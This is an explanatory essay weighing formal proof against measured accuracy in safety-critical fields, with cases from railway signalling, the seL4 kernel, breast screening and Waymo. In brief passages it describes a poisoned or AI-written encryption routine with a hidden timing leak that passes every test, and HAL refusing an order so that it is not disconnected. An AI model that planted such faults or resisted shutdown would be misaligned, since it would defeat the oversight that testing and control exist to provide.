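# Are provable conclusions from symbolic reasoning still worth having in high-stakes fields that use neural networks?

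## What a proof guarantees and what a neural network offers instead

Symbolic reasoning derives conclusions from explicit statements by fixed rules of inference. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are one example. Symbolic methods dominated artificial intelligence research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Neural networks overtook them after about 2012, largely because neural networks cope with images and speech, which hand-written rules handle badly. People still use symbolic methods where they want to be able to check an answer, for instance in chip design and railway signalling.

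Platzer (2024), a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, writes that anyone can interpret an operator in a logical formula, while the weight of a single neuron is hard to interpret. The advantage of neural networks, in Platzer's account, is their simple and powerful mechanism for learning to reproduce their training data. A symbolic program can therefore support its answer with a derivation that others can check line by line, whereas the evidence for a network's answer is usually how often the network has been right before.

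A neural network's track record is enough support for a film recommendation. Whether an answer is backed by a proof or by a track record starts to matter in high-stakes fields, where errors can lead to death, loss of liberty or large financial losses.

### Premises, rules and proofs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes a reasoning problem as a conclusion and a collection of assumptions, or premises. An inference rule permits deriving a new statement from existing ones based only on their form. The most familiar rule derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p". For example, a program can use it to derive "the southern signal shows red" from the premises "if the northern route holds the lock, the southern signal shows red" and "the northern route holds the lock", without any information about what a signal is. A proof is a chain of such steps from the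 premises to the conclusion.

Logicians write Γ ⊢ α when the rules derive the conclusion α from the premises Γ, and Γ ⊨ α when α is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A set of rules is sound if Γ ⊢ α always implies Γ ⊨ α, so that true premises never yield a false conclusion. It is complete if the reverse holds, so that the rules can derive everything that follows from the premises. The encyclopedia ranks soundness higher. An incomplete program only fails to prove some truths, but an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true information. In safety work, incompleteness wastes engineers' time on false alarms, while unsoundness can let a dangerous design through.

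A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the system, as modelled, meets its specification on every input covered. Solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of constraints can all be true at once, do much of the proving. A SAT solver handles constraints on variables that are either true or false, and an SMT solver also handles arithmetic and other theories.

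*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) explains how a SAT solver verifies a railway system. Let P describe the control system, D the track and its surroundings, and R the safety requirement. The engineer wants to prove that R follows from P and D, written P, D ⊨ R. The solver therefore checks the formula P ∧ D ∧ ¬R, which means that everything behaves as described but the requirement fails. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the requirement holds in every case. Any assignment that does satisfy it is a counterexample, a specific situation in which the system breaks the requirement. Counterexamples from real systems can have thousands or millions of variables, and the paper is about making them readable.

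Solvers and provers are large programs, so they have bugs. One remedy is to make the prover write out its full proof for a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Paulson (2022) discusses the standard behind this idea in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. The proof may take up several megabytes, but the program that verifies it can stay small, and anyone who doubts the result can run their own checker. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the trusted core of the checker is called the kernel. Volunteers and researchers have written independent kernels in other languages, and the Lean developers (2026) note that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Some doubt remains because, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024), soundness bugs are rare but tend to occur where the developer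 never considered the error condition and nobody wrote a test.

### Two signals and one set of points

A proof can cover every case without trying each one. For example, two railway routes run over the same set of points (the movable rails at a junction). Signal A guards the route from the north, and signal B guards the route from the south. If both signals are green, two trains may meet on the points.

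The device that prevents this is an interlocking. The model of it here has three parts: the colour of A, the colour of B, and a lock on the points whose value is "free", "A" or "B". That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conceivable states. At the start both signals are red and the lock is free. The system then moves one step at a time, by these rules:

| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for A | lock is free | lock becomes A |
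| Clear signal A | lock is A | signal A turns green |
| Restore signal A | signal A is green | signal A turns red |
| Release from A | lock is A, signal A is red, the train has left the points | lock becomes free |

Four more rules do the same for B. The lock is separate from the signals because a signal returns to red soon after a train passes it, while the train is still on the points.

The requirement is that the two signals are never green at the same time. *Lecture 04* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), from an introductory MIT course, gives a method that can be used to prove this. A property is "preserved" if, whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in every state one step later. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. By the lecture's Invariant Principle, a property that holds at the start and is preserved is an invariant. The proof is by induction.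 The property holds after zero steps, and if it holds after n steps, it also holds after n + 1 because it is preserved.

The natural first attempt, applying this directly to "never both green", fails even though the statement is true. The statement holds at the start, and reserving, restoring and releasing cannot break it because they turn no signal green. The problem is clearing signal A, which requires only that the lock is A. "Never both green" does not rule out a state in which the lock is A while signal B is already green, and clearing A from that state would make both signals green. The system never reaches that state in a real run, but the argument has not yet shown this.

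Each step of the proof works if we prove a stronger claim, that a signal is green only while the lock holds that signal's letter. The lock has only one value at a time, so two signals can't be green at once.

- At the start no signal is green, so the property holds.
- Reserving for A requires a free lock. With a free lock both signals must be red, and they stay red.
- Clearing A requires the lock to be A, so B must be red. Afterwards A is green and the lock is A, as the property demands.
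- Restoring A removes a green and leaves the lock alone.
- Releasing from A requires the lock to be A, so B is red, and it requires A to be red too. The lock becomes free with both signals red.

The same argument applies to the other four rules with the letters swapped. Nine of the twelve states satisfy "never both green". Only five satisfy the stronger property, and those five are exactly the states the system can reach. The proof covers every sequence of steps of any length, including those no timetable would produce.

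Finding the stronger property is often the skilled part of the work. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, a 2026 railway study, found that 21 of 25 safety properties were already preserved. The researchers had to extend the other four by hand.

The same method works at full scale. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool for checking the software of British main-line interlockings. A typical installation has about 2^2,000 potentially reachable states, so tests could cover only a tiny fraction of them. SafeCap instead checks about 50 invariants against about 10,000 possible state updates, which takes about 500,000 small proofs. The team had verified 26 real interlockings, and in trials the tool found known errors in minutes where manual checks would have taken weeks. The prover was incomplete,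 but fewer than 1 in 10,000 provable statements went unproved and were reported as false alarms. At that stage, SafeCap supplemented manual checking rather than replacing it.

### What 99.9% accuracy leaves open

Suppose a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, reads medical scans with 99.9% accuracy. Over a million scans, it makes about 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the count will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, so the hospital knows fairly precisely how many results are wrong, but not which patients received them.

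Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish accuracy, which is a property of an average over many inputs, from certification, which is a property of one output. They argue that even when a model is 99.9% accurate, the model alone cannot establish whether a particular output is correct. A health service choosing between two screening programmes may need only the average, but a patient who has received her result needs certification of that result.

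Neural networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer, which lets staff look again at the doubtful cases. But Kong and colleagues point out that these scores are often badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated score would only give the error rate for a group of cases. Among all the scans with a score of 99.9%, one in a thousand would be wrong, and the score wouldn't show which one.

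A certificate is evidence attached to one output that lets anyone check that the output is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the problem of deciding whether the dots in a network can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red dot to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If a certifying program answers yes, it also supplies the colouring, which the user can check line by line. If it answers no, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around that loop, which is impossible with an odd number of lines, so no valid colouring exists. The user can confirm this without trusting the program or understanding how it found the loop. However, many outputs have no such certificate. For example, nobody knows what evidence a scan-reading network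 could attach to "no tumour" that a non-specialist could quickly verify.

The accuracy figure also describes only the inputs on which it was measured. It may not hold under distribution shift, when the inputs a system meets in use differ from those inputs. Kong and colleagues give an example from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural solver from 2019, solved 98.3% of test puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits filled in, but only 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34, although the rules were the same. A later network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, so the size of SATNet's drop is a poor guide to current systems. But the drop could not have been predicted from the 98.3% figure. A sound Sudoku solver's guarantee is not affected by such a shift, because it does not depend on the distribution of puzzles.

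The two kinds of system are not always as distinct as they are in these cases. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a range, from networks that learn without any stated requirement and need outside validation to networks with a requirement built into their architecture.

### What a proof does not promise

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. One example in Kong and colleagues' survey is NeurASP, a system in which a neural network reads the digits from a picture of a Sudoku and a symbolic solver fills in the rest. The solver's answer satisfies every constraint for the digits it receives, but if the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the solver can correctly solve the wrong puzzle.

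The signal example has the same weakness. One rule releases the lock when "the train has left the points", which in practice is detected by equipment on the track. If that equipment fails, two trains can still collide even though the proof remains valid. The model also leaves out drivers, who, as Iliasov and colleagues note, occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal. For reasons like these, their tool checks designs against agreed signalling principles rather than trying to prove that collisions cannot happen. The requirement can also be too weak. An interlocking that kept both signals red forever would satisfy "never both green" but would stop all trains from moving.

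Whoever decides about a person's rights has a logical responsibility as well as a duty to be correct. Logical responsibility is the duty to show that a decision follows from stated facts and rules. An office that refuses someone a disability pension must give that person the rule, the facts and the step from one to the other, even if its error rate across all applicants is low. Pearce (2024), in *Logic, Accountability and Design*, separates technical explanation from justification using HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL refuses an order and explains that it has read the crew's lips and that disconnection would cut the mission's probability of success to 0.05%. That may be an accurate account of how the refusal came about, but it does not justify the refusal. A formal derivation can also fail as a justification, since the rule may be unjust, but the applicant can at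 least see the rule and contest it.

There are three main views on what should justify a decision in high-stakes fields. Advocates of proof hold that nobody should act on a high-stakes conclusion unless it has been derived from stated premises. Advocates of measurement hold that people should rely on the system with the best record, even if nobody can prove its answers, because a worse record means more people harmed. Others would have a network propose an answer and a symbolic checker accept or reject it. Kong and colleagues defend this approach for problems with strict rules that someone can write down, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one and breaking a rule has serious consequences.

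## The view that high-stakes conclusions should be proved

De Moura (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that "testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee." He created Lean, and his employer has an interest in the argument. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, describes him as a vice-president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which uses Lean in production, and as chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean.

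De Moura calls testing and proof complementary. He says tests catch bugs quickly and with little effort, but one proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Meijer (2026) is stricter about AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. In *Return of the Theorem*, he argues that an agent should take no action until someone has formally verified that the action is safe.

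### The argument from the worst case

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In some settings a single error is intolerable.
2. If an input exists that triggers an error, someone or something will eventually supply it.
3. People can state precisely what the system must never do.
4. Therefore the evidence should cover every possible input, not a sample.

Testing estimates the probability that a system will fail on an input from ordinary use. The expected loss per use is that probability multiplied by the loss from a failure, and an organisation may reasonably accept it when the probability is small. An attacker, however, chooses the input, and one who finds an input that makes the system fail causes the full loss, however rare such inputs are in ordinary use. A proof is meant to show that no such inputs exist.

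Suppose a program that reads incoming messages fails on one message in a trillion. A million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault. At 1,000 ordinary messages a second, one machine would fail about once every 32 years, and a thousand machines would have a failure about every twelve days. An attacker who finds the bad message by studying the code can send it whenever they like.

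Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders have to find every bug because attackers need only one good one. Galois works on formal verification, so it too has something to gain from this view. Its main example is the Firefox browser. With help from several AI models, including Claude Mythos, Mozilla found and repaired 423 of the browser's security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Those bugs had survived years of ordinary checking. But the example also shows that better bug-finding helps defenders, and the count doesn't show how many bugs remain.

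De Moura adds that the code's author may be hostile too. Someone who poisons an AI model's training data could plant faults designed to slip past a known set of tests. He also imagines an AI system rewriting the software that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but one step takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an eavesdropper who measures the time can learn about the key. Comparing outputs would not reveal this, because every output is correct. An attempt to prove that running time does not depend on the key would fail at that step.

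The premise that people can state the rules is the most restrictive of the three. It holds for "two trains must not receive the same stretch of track". De Moura suggests a way to extend it: a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification, and engineers then prove that a fast program always gives the same answers. That works for data compression, but nobody has an obviously correct slow program for recognising a tumour. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, who favour combining networks with symbolic reasoning, list the lack of a complete formalisation in almost all applications among the obstacles that held back purely logical AI. The worst-case argument therefore supports proof for particular conclusions, such as "this command came from the ground station", and not for everything a high-stakes system does. (The duty to give people reasons for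 decisions about them is a separate ground for wanting a derivation.)

### Paris Métro Line 14

RATP, the operator of the Paris Métro, turned to proof after testing had missed dangerous faults. Bonvoisin (2016), who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, recounts the history in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*. In the late 1980s, after a supplier had finished validating SACEM, a train-control system for line A, trials on the track showed unsafe behaviour. Experts then checked the software by formal proof, without any tools, and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989 (Bonvoisin, 2017, slides for the talk *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*).

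RATP then paid for a toolkit to support the B method and required its supplier to use the method for the driverless Line 14. In B, engineers write an abstract description of the software and its invariants, such as "no train has permission to enter a section that another train may occupy". They turn the description into code in stages. At each stage the tool generates proof obligations, small statements that must all hold for the new version to be consistent with the old one. The resulting theorem is that the safety-critical software keeps its invariants under every sequence of inputs, provided the assumptions about the trains and the trackside equipment hold.

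*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, reports 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved about 92% of the obligations automatically, and people guided the proofs of the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months. RATP's slides give 150,000 lines of Ada, but the two counts may cover different parts of the software.

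Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had never needed any modification. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports more than 25 years of reliability, though CLEARSY distributes the toolkit and so has an interest in the claim.

RATP's later experience is more informative than Line 14's clean record. From 2010, its engineers applied proof to software that suppliers had already developed and validated by their own methods. Each time, according to Bonvoisin, they found unsafe bugs that the validation had missed. Replacing validation tests with proof also cut the validation workload by roughly 25%, although the first use on a new product cost about as much as conventional methods. Bonvoisin doesn't say how many bugs they found or estimate how often the bugs would have caused harm. He also says RATP has nearly mastered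 its safety-critical software but concedes that it is far from mastering the safety of the whole railway system.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel that an Australian research group designed to be proved correct. According to the group's own site, Trustworthy Systems, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C when the group finished the main proof in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of them.

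The main theorem is functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything outside its specification. Formally, C ⊆ S, where C is the set of behaviours that the code can produce and S is the set that the specification allows. Any safety property true of everything in S is then true of everything in C, so engineers can prove it about the short specification instead of the long program.

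Secrecy needs more care, because code can meet its specification and still reveal a secret. For example, if a specification allows a program to answer either 0 or 1, the program can answer with the value of a secret bit. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, therefore had to remove such freedom from the specification and update the earlier proofs, which took about 18 person-months. They could then prove confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot learn about another without permission. They also proved integrity, meaning that no program can change data that the access rules do not let it change.

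The effort was large:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof of functional correctness | 20.5 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

About 9 of the 20.5 person-years went into general methods and tools. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years including its correctness proof, twice the estimate for building such a system conventionally with no assurance. The first one cost $362 a line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software certified to a lower level of assurance. Changes to the kernel also have to be verified. One new system call took a day to design and write, and up to a week to verify. A major extension took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

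Before the main work of proving the C code began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because student projects are not a full test campaign.

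The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. A functional defect is a departure from the specification, and the developers still run tests to check that the specification is what they intended. Over the same period, they found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions rely on, including the code that starts the machine. The comparison is useful because the same team wrote both kinds of code, but it is imperfect because the unverified parts include some of the hardest to get right, such as support for several processors at once.

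### The helicopter trials

Between 2013 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The main target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that a "red team" of attackers broke into the original version in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

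Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which passes commands to the flight computer. They put seL4 underneath and divided the software into compartments. One held the camera software, still running on ordinary Linux, and another held the code that checked commands from the ground. The integrity theorem implies that the camera software could not alter anything in the other compartments, provided the engineers had set up the access rules correctly. Fisher adds in *Formal Methods at Scale* that HACMS researchers proved several properties of the wider system, including protection against malformed and unauthorised messages.

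DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera compartment, but they could not break out of it. They failed again with the helicopter in flight and two test pilots aboard. The team had all the code and documentation, so secrecy does not explain the result.

DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the compartment. The developers are more careful in their article, writing that much of the helicopter's software had no proof and that the step from the theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

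The trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from proof. The old mission computer ran a single large application on Linux, and the new one had separate compartments, rewritten components and a verified kernel. A fairer comparison would have had the red team attack the same compartments running on a good unverified kernel.

### A compiler and a set of access rules

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and a mistake in translation can make a correct program behave incorrectly. CompCert, a compiler for C, has a machine-checked proof that, for every program it accepts, the translated program behaves only as the original permits.

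The evidence on CompCert comes from tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors. Its developers' paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 project quotes, reports bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested, where most optimisation takes place, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith had found wrong translations in earlier versions, in parts that the proof did not cover. Because all the compilers were tested with the same tool, this is a better comparison than any in the records of Line 14 or the helicopter.

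Amazon applies proof to rules that its customers write. A company that stores data with AWS protects it with a policy, a list of rules about who may read or change what. These rules interact, and the company may want to know whether anyone outside it can read a file. AWS's tool Zelkova checks this with an SMT solver, which, as in the railway case, searches for a violation, here a request from an outsider that the policy allows. If none exists, no outsider can read the file under that policy.

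That theorem concerns one policy. AWS has also verified Cedar, an engine that applies policies to allow or deny each request, and de Moura cites it as an example of Lean in production. A proof about an engine can cover every policy it might read. For example, it can show that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. Here too, the requirement can be too weak. If a company has listed a contractor as an insider, a policy that gives the contractor too much access will still pass a check on outsiders' access. De Moura does not say how many errors these proofs have prevented.

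### How much of the record is due to proof

Every success above involved a component with a narrow job that engineers could describe exactly, and they often shaped the component to suit the proof. Klein and colleagues chose a design that would keep verification manageable and made 54 changes to the C code purely to make the proof easier. Trustworthy Systems concedes that cost had also previously limited formal methods to "only as absolutely necessary" applications. The record leaves out projects that attempted a proof and gave up, so it cannot show how often the approach works.

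Nearly all the reports come from people with a stake in the result: the operator that paid for the method, the company that distributes the tool, the kernel's developers and the agency that funded the trials. The reports also lack control groups. A clean record on Line 14 would be strong evidence if similar lines with well-tested but unproved software had suffered dangerous failures. Such software exists, because the European railway standard recommended formal methods but also allowed processes based entirely on tests. But Bonvoisin does not compare the failure records of proved and unproved software.

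The better evidence comes from software that engineers tested and then proved. RATP found bugs in products that its suppliers had already validated. The choice of easy components cannot explain this, because the tests and the proofs covered the same code. Together with the Csmith results, these bugs make it likely that proof removes faults that competent testing misses, at least in software of this kind. This evidence does not show how many accidents those faults would have caused.

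Advocates of proof accept that the proved parts are small but argue that they are the parts that matter. On Line 14, the engineers verified only the safety-critical properties, which the mailing-list post calls "the relevant part." The helicopter's developers expected the Linux compartment to have security holes but did not need to fix them, because a verified kernel of about 10,000 lines confined any intruder to that compartment. If a small component can confine a large one, the effort of proof depends on the size of the small one. De Moura and Galois also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce.

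This is a good reply when the danger is one part of a system interfering with another. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the returns diminish when safety depends on the behaviour of many trusted components, or of very large ones. An attacker who controlled the helicopter's camera compartment could still send false data to the mission manager, the program that directs the flight. The mission manager checks what it receives, but those checks are only as good as the rules written for them. If the helicopter chose its landing site from the camera's pictures, a false picture that passed the checks could make it land in the wrong place, even though every theorem about seL4 still held.

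## The view that measured performance matters more than proof

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient who has to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. A ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients, and it is hard to say how patients would benefit in return.

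The two cure rates don't show which patients each would fail to cure. Out of 100 patients, the machine fails to cure 10 and the human fails to cure 20. If the human would also have failed to cure those 10, nobody is worse off with the machine. If the two groups do not overlap, switching to the machine cures 20 patients whom the human would not have cured, but fails to cure 10 whom the human would have. The net gain is 10 either way, so a patient who knows nothing more about her own case should choose the machine. A patient who knows she is in a group for which the machine does badly may do better with the human.

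Hinton's question also assumes that both rates are accurate, that they come from similar patients, and that the machine will keep performing as well as it has so far. Someone has to establish each of these by measurement, and much of the disagreement in real cases is about whether anyone has done so.

### Why there may be nothing to prove

To prove that a car stops for every pedestrian, engineers need to define "pedestrian" in terms of the numbers the car receives from its cameras and other sensors. A definition that requires two visible legs misses a woman in a long coat and a man in a wheelchair. One loose enough to include them will probably include a statue. Engineers can instead train a program on a million labelled pictures, but then they can only find out whether it labels a new picture correctly by trying it.

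Diagnosing tumours from X-rays raises a further difficulty for proof. A biopsy settles whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer, and two women with nearly identical X-rays can get different biopsy results. So no rule for diagnosing cancer from an X-ray is true in every case, and there is no theorem to prove, however carefully someone writes the definitions. An X-ray can support at most a probability, which people estimate by counting cases.

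Waiting for a proof can also cause harm. If the old system makes errors at rate b, the new one at a lower rate a, and there are n cases a year, each year of delay causes n(b − a) avoidable errors. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which deploying automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The formula leaves out public reaction, however. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) recall in *Rise of the machines* that one notorious crash was enough to end Uber's programme and another to end Cruise's, so a premature launch can also delay the benefit.

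Doctors already use treatments they cannot explain, such as lithium, but *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) adds that patients may still want reasons they can understand.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence from medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first rated each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system highlighting suspicious areas. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have differed only in how their mammograms were read.

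The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

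| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer therefore goes too far in presenting the difference as a reduction that the AI achieved. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A health service using AI-supported reading would therefore probably miss no more cancers than before, or only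 slightly more, with much less work for radiologists.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the extra 65 may have surfaced after the two years. Others may be so slow-growing that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. In the AI's favour, 270 of the cancers found at screening with AI were early-stage invasive ones, against 217 without it, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*. Data on deaths would help to settle the matter, but the published outcomes do not include any.

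MASAI also differs from Hinton's surgeon example because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers said that the study does not support replacing radiologists. The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Still, it answered a practical question about which screening programme to run, and it required no proof about the network.

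### Driverless cars and human drivers

The evidence on driving comes from comparing crash rates, because nobody can randomly assign traffic to human or automated drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. In that last category, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes are counted regardless of fault. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently for 56.7 million miles.

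A company's analysis of its own product needs an outside check, and Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger provide one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, they compared the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of automated cars with police records of crashes by human drivers.

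Crash counts are hard to compare because the operators had to report even trivial contact, such as a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

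| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

The two analyses find similar overall reductions in injury crashes, but Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS makes no such allowance, and its region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Each choice is defensible, and Waymo and the IIHS each treat the self-driving cars' crashes in a way that roughly matches their own benchmark. But the size of a measured advantage depends on these judgements, much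 as the value of a proof depends on the specification.

Empty cars create another bias, because fewer people can be injured when a car has nobody inside. About half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes across several operators caused an injury, against 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points in response to airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which the car's own airbag went off were 95% rarer for Waymos than for human-driven cars, which makes it unlikely that empty cars account for most of the improvement.

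The comparison with average drivers sets a fairly low standard. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo therefore also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Compared with people driving recent car models, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone. (How many miles would be enough is a separate problem.)

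The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is strong. It applies to the whole service, including its sensors, conventional software and the staff who advise cars remotely, rather than to a neural network alone. It is also weak evidence about other companies, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison.

### Faults that a good average can hide

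A crash record leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. The Robot Report recounts that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Waymo planned a software recall and said nobody had been hurt. None of these incidents would have worsened the injury figures. Yet "do not pass a school bus that has stopped for children" is a rule people can state, unlike the definition of a pedestrian.

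A recall in May 2026 shows the difference between recognising a hazard and acting on it correctly. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Nobody can prove that a car will recognise every flood, but the rule "if you detect a lane that may be impassable, stop before it" can be stated without defining what a flood looks like to a camera. The argument that there is nothing to prove therefore applies only to recognising the hazard.

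Other faults combine both problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results could not have revealed this fault.

Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake, whereas one driver's carelessness does not make other drivers careless. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks if one spreads its errors out and the other may produce many in the same week, after a bad update or a sudden change in conditions.

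Advocates of measurement can answer that monitoring found these faults, that recalls exist to correct them, and that human drivers pass school buses too. This is a persuasive argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it doesn't establish whether the next version is safe. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, and the company uses separate tests and acceptance criteria to approve each new one. The crash record later shows whether that approval was sound.

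### How written rules fared in medicine

The case for measurement also draws on the record of symbolic systems. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules that doctors had helped write. Many rules included a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, so MYCIN's advice was not strictly a proof. But a doctor could ask which rules had led to it.

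Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to doctors, including five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists.

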